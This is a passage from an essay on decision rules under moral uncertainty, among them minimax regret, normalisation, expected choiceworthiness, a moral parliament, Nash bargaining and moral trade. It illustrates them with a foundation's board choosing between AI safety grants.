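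Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparing views through principles they share, though only for classes of theories with enough in common. This can fail even for views that look very similar. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the worse off. Both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but using "one more person saved" as the common unit gives no fixed exchange rate between them. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and the prioritarian takes the square root of each lifespan. If the people have lived 16 years so far, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they have lived 64 years, it equals nearly twice as many.

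### Rescaling the views

Another approach, called normalisation, is to give up on finding the true exchange rate and rescale each view's scores so that all the views have equal influence.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version, range normalisation, that treats the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. Each view's best grant scores 1, its worst scores 0, and the others are scaled proportionally in between. On the total view, conflict reduction is 30 points above the worst grant in a range of 70, so it scores 0.43 and its regret is 0.57.

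MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. The table shows each grant's largest regret under four ways of setting the scale.

| Grant | As first scored | Total view × 10 | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
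| Conflict reduction | 40 | 400 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Worst-case safeguards | 80 | 700 | 1.00 | 2.45 |

The last two columns stay the same whether the chair multiplies her scores by ten or by a million. Conflict reduction wins in both.

Range normalisation makes that result almost automatic. Every view's best grant scores 1, so a grant's regret is 1 minus its score, and minimax regret means picking the grant with the highest worst score. Any grant that comes last on some view scores 0 there and so has the largest possible regret. If only one of the three grants never comes last, it must win.

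Variance normalisation uses all the scores instead of only the highest and lowest. Suppose two views score ten grants. The first gives five grants 100 and five 0, while the second gives one grant 100 and nine 0. Under range normalisation, the gap between a good and a bad grant is the same on both views. But the first view's scores have a standard deviation of 50, against 30 for the second, so the first view has more influence on the result. Variance normalisation corrects for this by giving more weight to the second view's preference for its one favourite.

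Andrew Sepielli objects that Lockhart's choice to equate the best and worst options across theories is arbitrary, since he could have equated, for example, the best and the average instead. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the aim is to give equally likely theories equal influence, and they argue that only variance normalisation does so. They accept that one can be unfair only to a person, not to a theory. This matters for a lone donor, because giving one of her moral views less influence is not unfair to anyone. On a board, though, each view belongs to a trustee, who can reasonably ask for as much influence as her colleagues have.

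Both methods assume that every view has equally much at stake in the decision, which may be false. If the secretary scores the three grants 50, 50.1 and 50.2, she hardly cares which one wins, yet normalisation makes her preferences count as much as anyone's. The chair may think that the whole future depends on the choice, and normalisation discards that belief. A foundation that makes grants every year should also worry about how its choices combine. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like other rules that avoid comparing theories, can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory than the opposite choices would have been.

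### Options that nobody picks

Suppose a fourth group asks for the $10 million, to campaign for a permanent ban on settling space. The treasurer scores this at 200, because suffering could then never spread beyond Earth. It scores −50 on the total view and −30 on the present-generation view. The best score on the suffering-focused view has risen from 100 to 200, so every other grant's regret on that view rises by 100.

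| Grant | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | 120 | 220 |
| Conflict reduction | 40 | 130 |
| Worst-case safeguards | 80 | 100 |
| Ban on settling space | – | 150 |

Adding the campaign to the options changes the choice from conflict reduction to the safeguards, even though the campaign itself is not chosen. That looks irrational, like a diner who orders fish, learns that lamb is also available, and switches to soup.

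One argument for the switch is that the treasurer now has more to lose from a compromise than before, and a board that wants to limit each member's sacrifice should take this into account. But this argument only works if the board might actually fund the campaign. If it never would have, the treasurer has lost nothing, and anyone who drafts the list can steer the result by adding proposals that have no chance of being funded.

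Normalisation prevents this switch, since conflict reduction still wins after either kind of rescaling, but it also makes the result sensitive to terrible options. Suppose the options also included a reckless project that scores −1,000 on the total and present-generation views and 0 on the suffering-focused view. Without normalisation, it would change nothing, because it is not the best option on any view. With normalisation, it would stretch the scales of the first two views so far that the differences between the serious proposals on those views would almost vanish, and the safeguards would win under both methods. MacAskill and colleagues trace most of the problems with Lockhart's proposal to its rescaling within one decision instead of across all possible decisions. Rescaling across all of them would prevent this effect, but someone would have to specify what all the possible decisions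 are and how much each one counts.

### Settling for good enough

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of cases. Here the cases are moral views, so the winning grant is the one that is good enough under the most views. If "good enough" means at least half of a view's best score, conflict reduction passes under all three views, takeover prevention under two and the safeguards under one. If it means at least three quarters, conflict reduction passes under none and takeover prevention wins with two. Conflict reduction is the sole winner at thresholds up to about 56% and ties with takeover prevention from there to 60%. The choice of grant therefore depends on the threshold, and Doss-Gollin calls setting that threshold a value judgement.

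A threshold set as a share of the best score has the opposite weakness to minimax regret. Multiplying a view's scores by a constant does not affect it, but adding a constant does. So far, zero has meant leaving the money unspent. If zero is instead set at each view's worst grant, conflict reduction scores only 30 out of 70 on the total view, so it misses the halfway mark and ties with takeover prevention.

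In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether robust satisficing makes sense as a rule for long-term policy. For simplicity, they consider only uncertainty about facts, not values, so their arguments apply to the trustees by analogy.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should settle for good enough. The economist Herbert Simon, who popularized satisficing, was describing people who look at options one at a time and save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. This reason doesn't apply to a board that already has every proposal in front of it. The philosopher Michael Slote held that a person may take less than the best even when the best is no harder to get, as when a seller accepts a good price for her house though she could easily get a higher one. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust satisficing need not go that far. It can serve as a test that any choice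 must pass, and other reasons, such as avoiding options that are plainly worse than another, can decide between those that pass.

Their own argument for settling for an acceptable policy comes from voting theory. It treats each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Under plurality voting, each voter backs only the policy it ranks first. Under approval voting, each voter backs every policy it finds acceptable, and robust satisficing works this way. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. Under plurality voting the mix wins. But if someone offers two versions of the mix, its supporters split evenly between them and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting most of them would back both versions, so splitting the option would not hurt it. This is useful because almost any policy or laboratory grant proposal can be divided into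 versions.

The protection depends on a threshold that stays the same when the list of options changes. RDM analysts usually define "good enough" as low regret, and Mogensen and Thorstad reject this because adding a new option can then make a previously acceptable option unacceptable. Setting the threshold at half of the best score has the same fault. When the proposal to ban space settlement is added, the suffering-focused view's threshold rises from 50 to 100, so conflict reduction loses that view's approval and falls into a tie with takeover prevention. With a fixed threshold of 50 on every view, the new proposal makes no difference.

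Lempert and colleagues favoured regret because decision makers want to avoid looking foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this matters much less, and that regret is also a poor way to describe catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, yet every policy would then have zero regret.

A fixed bar also lets the board do without a common unit or an agreed zero if each trustee names the lowest score she would accept on her own scale. If she rescaled her scores, her bar would move with them. Mogensen and Thorstad leave strategic voting aside because sets of probabilities cannot act strategically, but a treasurer can raise her bar until only her favourite proposal passes. A board could limit this by asking for the bars before it opens the proposals. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede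 that some other voting method, without any threshold, may be better still.

### Counting cases and counting views

It is unclear whether methods for deep uncertainty work without agreed probabilities, as they are meant to. To say that a policy succeeds in "most" cases, an analyst needs some way to measure how many cases there are, and such a measure looks a lot like a probability. The share of successes also depends on which cases the analyst samples, as with the survival grant in the toy model. Doss-Gollin describes a dike that meets its target in 70% or 90% of cases, depending on how the analyst samples sea-level rise.

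Mogensen and Thorstad take the charge seriously, partly because the rule's predecessors used probabilities openly. A robustness measure from 1972 gives the same answers as treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring them 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Saying that the analyst is only weighing different sets of probabilities against one another doesn't answer the charge, because averaging the sets with those weights produces a single set.

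Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the things weighed is correct. Someone whose evidence is too thin to support any exact probability may think that no single set in the collection is correct, and then a measure of how many sets favour a policy is not a probability. But this reply does not work for possible futures, because exactly one of them will happen. They find the charge harder to answer in that case, and RDM analysts mostly test their options against futures.

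When applied to moral views, the objection is more serious for a lone donor than for a board of trustees. If the donor thinks that exactly one of three views is right and counts their approvals equally, she is acting as if each had a one-in-three chance of being right. Trustees who each cast a vote are sharing power, and they can do that without assuming anything about whose view is likely to be true.

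Counting views also lets people give a view more weight by splitting it. If the suffering-focused view is split into strict and moderate versions with the same scores, its approvals count twice. At the three-quarters threshold, the safeguards would then tie with takeover prevention. Minimax regret avoids this problem because copying a column does not change the largest number in any row. But adding one extreme view can completely change its result.

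### The charge of extreme caution

Critics say that minimax regret takes ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, to an extreme. The rule judges each grant as if all the weight fell on the moral view under which its regret is largest. It therefore protects against every possible set of credences, including ones that no trustee would defend.

A donor might give the suffering-focused view a credence of 1% and divide the rest between the other two views in the same proportion as before. Takeover prevention then has an expected score of 95 and conflict reduction 56, yet minimax regret still picks conflict reduction. If she drops the suffering-focused view as too unlikely to matter, takeover prevention has zero regret under both remaining views, so the rule picks it instead. The choice of intervention can therefore depend on whether a view falls just above or just below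 the cut-off for being considered, and nobody has a principled way to set that cut-off.

For a lone donor who has credences, this objection seems to me decisive.

A board, by contrast, has no shared credences to average, so it needs a rule that works without weights. Limiting the largest sacrifice is a reasonable candidate, though voting and bargaining are others. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophy paper on these methods, defends them as procedures for institutions that deliberate together, rather than as definitions of the right choice. Even if the right choice is whatever has the highest expected value, a group may not find it by trying to calculate expected values.

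Partial agreement on the weights may also be enough. Takeover prevention beats conflict reduction by 40 points on both the total and the present-generation view, and loses by 90 on the suffering-focused view. It has the higher expected score whenever the suffering-focused view gets less than about 31% of the weight, however the board divides the rest. As with w in the toy model, nobody has to settle on an exact weight, though the treasurer, who is sure of her view, would give the suffering-focused view far more than 31%.

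### Climate policy as a test case

Economists have already used minimax regret on disputes that are partly moral. Iverson (2012), in *Communicating Trade-offs amid Controversial Science*, considered a group that must agree on a climate target while its members disagree about both the science and how much the environment matters relative to economic growth. According to Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Iverson applied minimax regret to the weights on these two objectives and to two disputed facts: how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and how much damage warming does. The calculations used DICE-2007, a well-known model of the climate and the economy. Iverson found that doing too little and doing too much are not equally bad mistakes, and that the difference is a strong argument against global inaction.

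Iverson (2013), in *Minimax regret discounting*, applied minimax regret to the discount rate, which sets how much less a cost counts for each year it is delayed. The rate depends partly on forecasts of economic growth and partly on how much weight future generations deserve. Iverson describes minimax regret as much less conservative than maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcome, because minimax regret gives equal weight to doing too little and too much.

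*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) combines seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, with six climate models. It works out the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, adds a policy of doing nothing, and calculates the regret of all 43 policies in every combination. It repeats this for nine settings of the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In every setting, the minimax-regret policy was one designed for a 2% rate, and in seven of the nine it kept peak warming below 2°C.

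The common-scale problem affects this result too. In the middle setting, the policies designed for a 7% rate have largest regrets between 4.7 and 13.5, while those designed for 1% never exceed 0.53. A low discount rate gives damage in the distant future a very large present value, so people who care about the distant future have much larger regrets and pull the choice towards their side. Present value puts all the costs into one currency, but a unit of regret may not matter equally to patient and impatient people. Range normalisation, which divides the regrets in each combination by the largest regret there, moves the choice from 2% to about 5%, with 4% and 6% close behind.

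DeCanio and colleagues admit that using the rule on a sharply divided population is a radical step, and that some people would prefer to treat such a dispute as a political contest. They defend the rule as a way to build consensus, since it limits how far policy departs from what anyone thinks best, but they did not ask any divided group whether it would accept the result. The people they consider also disagree only about how much future damage counts, while the trustees disagree about whether takeover prevention does good or harm.

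### Views that forbid

The rights-based view does not fit easily into any of these tables. Many of its supporters believe in constraints, which forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, even to prevent several more acts of the same kind. Scoring such an act at −50 would imply that a large enough benefit could make up for it, which they deny. Normalisation would make this worse, because it would reduce the prohibition's weight to that of any other view's preferences.

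But a constraint cannot forbid every risk of a violation either, because that would rule out ordinary acts such as driving a friend to the airport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reviews several solutions, including a threshold that forbids, for example, any act with more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. The figure is arbitrary, and small risks add up. Ten grants that each carry a 0.05% risk would pass separately, yet together they carry a risk of about 0.5%. Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply to each person's risk rather than the total. This helps little with AI catastrophe, which would kill everyone at once, so each person's risk equals the overall risk.

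Another way is to rank violations above everything else, but people would then have to minimise the chance of a violation, whatever benefits they had to give up. A milder version keeps ordinary scores but caps the value of benefits. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify definitely killing someone innocent, but a benefit near the cap could justify an almost 10% risk of doing so, which many supporters of rights would find shocking.

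A board's simplest solution is probably to remove the forbidden proposals first, as in an RDM study with constraints, and then compare the rest. Most AI safety grants should pass this step because they are meant to reduce risks to other people.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose the fourth trustee thinks a permanent ban on settling space would violate the rights of future generations. If the board rules out the campaign before calculating the regrets, conflict reduction wins. If it calculates the regrets first, the forbidden campaign still raises the suffering-focused view's best score to 200, and worst-case safeguards win.

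## The rival approach: weighing moral views, or letting them bargain and trade

A donor who uses minimax regret gets the same answer whether she thinks the suffering-focused view has a 1% or a 60% chance of being right. If she has an opinion about that chance, the rule wastes it. The obvious alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighing each moral view by how likely it is to be right. If p(v) is her credence in view v and S(a, v) is again the score of grant a on that view, she picks the grant with the highest

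E(a) = Σ p(v) × S(a, v),

where the sum runs over all the views. The lone donor from the minimax regret example, whose credences and scores carry over here, funds takeover prevention by this rule.

### Why weigh at all

MacAskill and Ord (2018) give the fullest short defence of this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* They argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. We can assign a probability to a moral view even though moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

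People often cannot tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone may be unsure whether chickens are persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes a being a person. It would be strange if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

MacAskill and Ord also describe a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, while splitting it would give each of them 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Giving the whole dose to either patient has an expected score of 50, while splitting it has an expected score of 73.5. Splitting is slightly wrong whichever view is right, yet it is clearly the sensible choice, and a doctor who acted on only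 one of the two views would never make it.

Hänni and Popper (2023) offer a more formal argument in a draft that builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. They show that any rational procedure for a one-off decision leads to the same choices as maximising some weighted sum of the views' scores. This counts against minimax regret, at least when one person is deciding, but it does not by itself show that the weights have to be her credences.

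### Acting on the view one believes most

A simpler rule is to act on the moral view with the highest credence. This needs no common scale and almost no arithmetic. The lone donor would follow the total view and fund takeover prevention.

But the result depends on how she counts views. Suppose she notices that her total view comes in three versions and her present-generation view in two, and that the differences don't affect these grants. If she splits her credence in each view evenly among its versions, none of the five gets more than 17%. The suffering-focused view, at 20%, becomes her favourite, and she has to fund the safeguards even though she is 80% sure that takeover prevention is better.

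Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, proposed counting two theories as one only if a person is certain that they will never disagree about any choice she faces. MacAskill and Ord reply that this makes the problem worse. Someone might be 98% sure that the worse off should get priority but unsure how much, with her credence split among 98 versions of that view at 1% each. If she gives the remaining 2% to plain utilitarianism, the rule requires her to act as a utilitarian.

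She could instead pick the option most likely to be right, which avoids the counting problem. But neither rule accounts for stakes. If she gives 51% credence to a view that makes the choice trivial and 49% to one that makes it a matter of life and death, she would follow the first view under either rule.

### Fanaticism

Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite fault, because a view with vast stakes can determine the choice even if the donor barely believes it. Suppose a campaign for a long pause in AI development scores −50 on the present-generation view, because people would die of ageing while they waited, and 10,000 on the total view, because it protects an enormous number of future lives. Under expected choiceworthiness, a donor who is 99% confident in the present-generation view and 1% confident in the total view should still fund the campaign, since 0.99 × (−50) + 0.01 × 10,000 =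 50.5.

Philosophers call this fanaticism. In AI safety it mostly helps the total and suffering-focused views, because both count everyone who may ever live. The present-generation view counts only roughly eight billion people, so the other two outweigh it.

Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but he gives 1% credence to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Because 1% of an infinite wrong is still infinite, the formula implies that he must not lie. If he also gives some credence to a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, as he presumably should, the formula gives no answer.

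Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty should also solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the leading solutions and finds that they do not carry over easily. One solution caps how much any outcome can matter. A person may be able to cap her own preferences, but on the total view each extra happy life adds as much as the last, and a donor who gives that view any credence cannot add a cap to it. Another solution is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false, such as a mugger's promise of astronomical riches in return for a wallet, but nobody knows that the total view is false.

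Baker also raises a problem with "amplified" theories. If all moral views share one scale, then for every view there is another with the same verdicts and reasons but a thousand times the stakes, and we have very little basis for choosing between the two. Suppose the lone donor gives 0.1% credence to a suffering-focused view amplified a thousandfold. The expected scores of the safeguards and conflict reduction rise to 138 and 129, while that of takeover prevention falls to 53. An amplified total view would shift the scores in the opposite direction, so her grant would depend on which of two tiny credences is larger, and she has no evidence about either.

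Normalisation prevents these problems by giving the views equal influence, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. Someone might be torn between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. After rescaling, she would have as much reason to spend her money on bowling as on famine relief.

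MacAskill and Ord also suggest treating absolute prohibitions as bare rankings of options and deciding by a voting rule when they are involved. That might suit the rights-based trustee, and it keeps a tiny credence in her view from swamping the rest. It doesn't help with views whose stakes are enormous but finite. A donor could also accept fanaticism, but Baker points out that the donor's top priority would then be to look for theories with ever larger infinite stakes, which would soon lead to comparative religion and mysticism.

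### A parliament in the head

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The donor imagines a parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates can negotiate by trading votes across motions, proposing new options or promising to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

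The lottery is meant to encourage compromise. A group with 51% of the seats can ignore everyone else under ordinary majority voting, but in a lottery even a small group's votes give its favourite some chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer the small group something better.

For the lone donor, a parliament of 100 has 50 total-view delegates, 20 suffering-focused delegates and 30 present-generation delegates. Without a deal, takeover prevention gets 80 votes and the safeguards get 20, which gives them 80% and 20% chances of being chosen. This lottery scores an average of 86 on the total view, 4 on the suffering-focused view and 74 on the present-generation view. The suffering-focused delegates offer to vote for conflict reduction instead of the safeguards if ten other delegates join them. Takeover prevention would then have a 70% chance and conflict reduction 30%. The averages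 would rise to 88, 7 and 78, so all three groups accept the deal.

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wanted, so Newberry and Ord have the donor take the option with the most votes while the delegates still believe the lottery is real. In this example, the suffering-focused delegates bargained for a 30% chance that did not exist. Takeover prevention wins by 70 to 30, which undoes the compromise and leaves the suffering-focused view with −20. One donor can deceive imaginary delegates without wronging anybody, but real trustees would soon notice the deception.

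In other cases the compromise survives. Newberry and Ord describe a diner, Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that adds vertebrates, 10% to one that adds all animals and 20% to a flat ban on pork. The human-welfare view, which she finds most likely, favours the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none of them strongly opposes. This is their judgement, and the example does not contain enough numbers to calculate the outcome.

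A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally credible views rank three grants A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A foundation that takes such choices one at a time may reverse itself every year. It could avoid this by settling every decision it will ever make in one bargain, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think some such defect is close to unavoidable. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty is too reckless about tiny chances of vast stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in its rankings.

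### What happens if the talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. Let d(v) be the score on view v if no agreement is reached, known as the disagreement point. The solution is the option that maximises

N(a) = Π [S(a, v) − d(v)]^p(v),

the product of every view's gain over the disagreement point, each raised to the power of the donor's credence. Because the gains are multiplied, an option that leaves any view with no gain has a product of zero. The formula therefore tends to favour options with something in them for everyone. It also needs no common scale. If the chair multiplies all her scores by ten, every option's product grows by the same factor and the winner stays the same. Splitting a view into identical copies changes nothing either.

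Choosing d is the hard part. Moral views in one person's head don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what each would do if talks broke down, as there is with two firms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for d. The table applies three of them to the lone donor, who may now divide the money between grants, on the assumption that half the money buys half the score.

| If there is no agreement | Takeover prevention | Conflict reduction | Total | Suffering-focused | Present-generation |
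|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money stays unspent | 34% | 66% | 74 | 39 | 64 |
| Each view gets its worst grant | 63% | 37% | 85 | 13 | 75 |
| A lottery picks one view's favourite | 71% | 29% | 89 | 6 | 79 |

The share for takeover prevention doubles without any change in her credences or scores. On the suffering-focused view, leaving the money in the bank is better than spending all of it on takeover prevention. That view therefore loses little if bargaining breaks down and can hold out for more, which is why it does best in the first row.

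Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness to bargaining, partly because the bargaining formula depends only on the average result under each moral view. Many donors who are torn between two causes like the idea of giving half to each. The formula can support this, but it equally supports tossing a coin and giving everything to one cause, which is not what those donors intend.

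Their other main worry is that the answer depends on how the donor groups her decisions. In their example, Jenny faces two choices and gives equal credence to two views. One view makes the first choice very important and the second trivial, and the other does the reverse. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she follows each view on the choice it makes important, and the outcome is almost the best possible on both views. A foundation would likewise get different answers from bargaining over each grant and from bargaining over ten years' budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow that fanaticism may still be a reason to prefer bargaining, although some disagreement points can produce fanatical results in bargaining too.

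### A parliament in software

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets anyone try these methods. The tool represents each worldview by how much importance, from 0 to 1, that worldview gives to items under five headings: which creatures count, whether they live now or later, whether adding good matters as much as preventing bad, what makes a life or a society go well, and how much risk is acceptable.

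They describe 19 made-up projects under matching headings. For example, a project might deliver 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Each project also has a "scale", the value it would produce if it succeeded and someone cared fully about all its effects, and a set of chances that it achieves nothing, does extremely well or backfires. The tool multiplies the shares by the worldview's weights and by the scale, and adjusts for risk. This gives every project a score under every worldview, and the user can feed these scores into any of several allocation methods.

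To model effective altruists, the makers started from a 2019 survey in which about 67% of respondents identified as utilitarians. They gave two thirds of the parliament's seats to utilitarian worldviews, and a quarter of those seats went to versions concerned only with suffering. The parliament then divided money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

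| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite worldview | Global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard health projects |
| Nash bargaining, or a share of the budget for each worldview | The widest mix |

Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, used this tool to compare rules and concluded that the method may matter more than the moral views, at least for someone with some credence in many of them. In one test he used only consequentialist worldviews and added a single project, on the worst pest-control practices, to the original nine. The allocation changed substantially under the Borda rule, a voting method that gives options points for their place in each ranking, but only a little under the other methods. Davis also reports that a small amount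 of risk aversion can move a lot of money, usually away from preventing catastrophes and towards global health and animals. Presumably this is because a project to prevent a catastrophe will most likely achieve nothing and may backfire, which is also true of most AI safety grants.

The tool's makers entered the scores by hand, after long discussions in which they found it hard to agree. They chose the default scales partly because these gave intuitive rankings, so the tool can't serve as evidence that the rankings are right. They could make a project called Artists without Borders the favourite of almost every worldview by turning up its scale far enough. A fund that warns the public about existential threats did badly under most methods at its default scale, which was already over 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. With a scale ten times larger, it did well under expected choiceworthiness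 and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting.

The comparison between methods is more reliable, because every row of the table uses the same inputs. It shows that a donor who has settled her ethics and her forecasts may still have most of the decision left to make, but not whether AI work deserves more or less money than work on shrimp. The tool's makers add that, for the worldviews popular among effective altruists, facts about the projects matter at least as much as moral uncertainty, and that the tool's format may not suit people who think in terms of duties.

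### Splitting the budget

A donor could give each moral view a share of the money instead of looking for one project that suits them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. One of their examples is the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's "worldview diversification". Expected choiceworthiness supports a split only if returns diminish enough that the last million spent on the best grant does less good than the first million spent on another.

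A lone donor who splits the budget by credence gives 80% to takeover prevention and 20% to the safeguards. This scores 86, 4 and 74 on the three views, the same as the lottery without a deal. On the suffering-focused view, the split achieves almost nothing, because the harm done by the money spent on takeover prevention cancels most of the good done by the safeguards. Splitting works well when the views merely favour different interventions, but badly when the intervention one view favours is harmful according to another.

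A split is also worse here than the third bargain in the table, which gives every view a little more, so the shares need not be final. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* proposes that each theory owns its share of the resources and may spend it, trade it or make contracts with it. The Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, has explored a similar "moral marketplace" within one person's mind, though trade makes more obvious sense between people.

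### Trading with someone who disagrees

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. He finds it fairly easy to give up meat and she can afford the money, so each gets more of what they value than they could have achieved alone.

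For example, suppose two AI safety donors have $10 million each. Tessa holds the total view and Sam the suffering-focused view. Tessa owns a firm whose engineers have spent years studying errors in AI training, so her money goes twice as far on worst-case safeguards, the cause Sam favors. Sam owns computers that takeover-prevention researchers need, so his money goes twice as far on takeover prevention, the cause Tessa favors. The scores per grant are the same as the lone donor's, but doubled where Tessa or Sam has an advantage.

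| What they fund | Total view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Each funds their own favourite | 130 | 80 |
| Both fund conflict reduction | 120 | 140 |
| Each funds the other's favourite | 260 | 160 |

Sam would like them both to fund conflict reduction, but Tessa would lose 10 points by agreeing. If they swap causes, both do better than under the compromise, and much better than on their own. But if swapping made their money go less than 1.75 times as far, Sam would prefer the compromise, because in a swap he has to put up with the harm he thinks takeover prevention does.

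Trade can help people even when their aims are directly opposed. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a fight over gun control. Both would rather the combined $2,000 went to Oxfam, so they can agree to give it there instead. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each expects the deal to set their cause back by the equivalent of $500, so they should accept if they value a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter of a dollar to the campaign. A donor who wants to ban advanced AI and one who wants to speed it up could likewise agree to fund something else, perhaps better security at AI laboratories.

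Whole communities could trade labour as well as money. The gains depend on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a job, rather than on who is best at it. Suppose a group of suffering-focused researchers could finish ten studies a year on takeover prevention or six on conflict between AI systems, while a total-view group could finish four on takeover prevention or five on conflict. The first group is better at both. If each group works on its own cause, they produce four takeover studies and six conflict studies. If the total-view group moves to conflict and the suffering-focused group spends four fifths of its time on takeover prevention and the rest on conflict, they produce 8 takeover studies and 6.2 conflict studies. Both groups gain as long as the suffering-focused group thinks takeover prevention is at least harmless. If they think it does harm, as Sam does, an extra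 fifth of a conflict study will not persuade them to trade.

### Cheating and threats

Tessa and Sam are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If Sam keeps the deal while Tessa quietly funds takeover prevention as well, the total view gets 300 instead of 260 and the suffering-focused view falls to −60. If Sam cheats while Tessa keeps the deal, the suffering-focused view gets 300 and the total view only 90. If both cheat, the total view is back at 130 and the suffering-focused view at 80.

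Ord suggests the usual remedies, such as checking receipts, repeating the deal every year or putting money in escrow. Grants are easier to check than a person's diet. He also notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break the deal if nobody could ever find out, so someone who thinks promises are binding, like the rights-based trustee, may be the best partner.

It is harder to know what the other side would have done anyway. If Tessa had been about to fund the safeguards regardless, Sam has given something up and gained nothing. Contracts can't fix this, and even Tessa may not know what would have happened without the trade. Ord thinks the problem is smallest over short periods and between people who trust each other's word.

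The same gap makes threats possible. Someone who sees no moral problem with eating meat might take it up in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. A donor could announce a grant she has no interest in making, only because a colleague would give a lot to prevent it. In bargaining terms, she moves the disagreement point so that failing to agree is worse for her colleague. Ord replies that if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That may be too hopeful, since each payment can make sense for the person who pays it, while others learn from it that threats work. Davis asks whether, in the imagined parliament, a view that demands the whole budget is a tough coalition partner or more like a terrorist with whom nobody should negotiate.

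Organised markets for moral trade have a short history. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of people swap votes between safe and contested states, and a federal appeals court later held that this was legal. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to match donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on how to advise its founder, and the site closed before making any trades, apparently over unresolved questions of campaign finance law.

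### When the methods agree, and whom they suit

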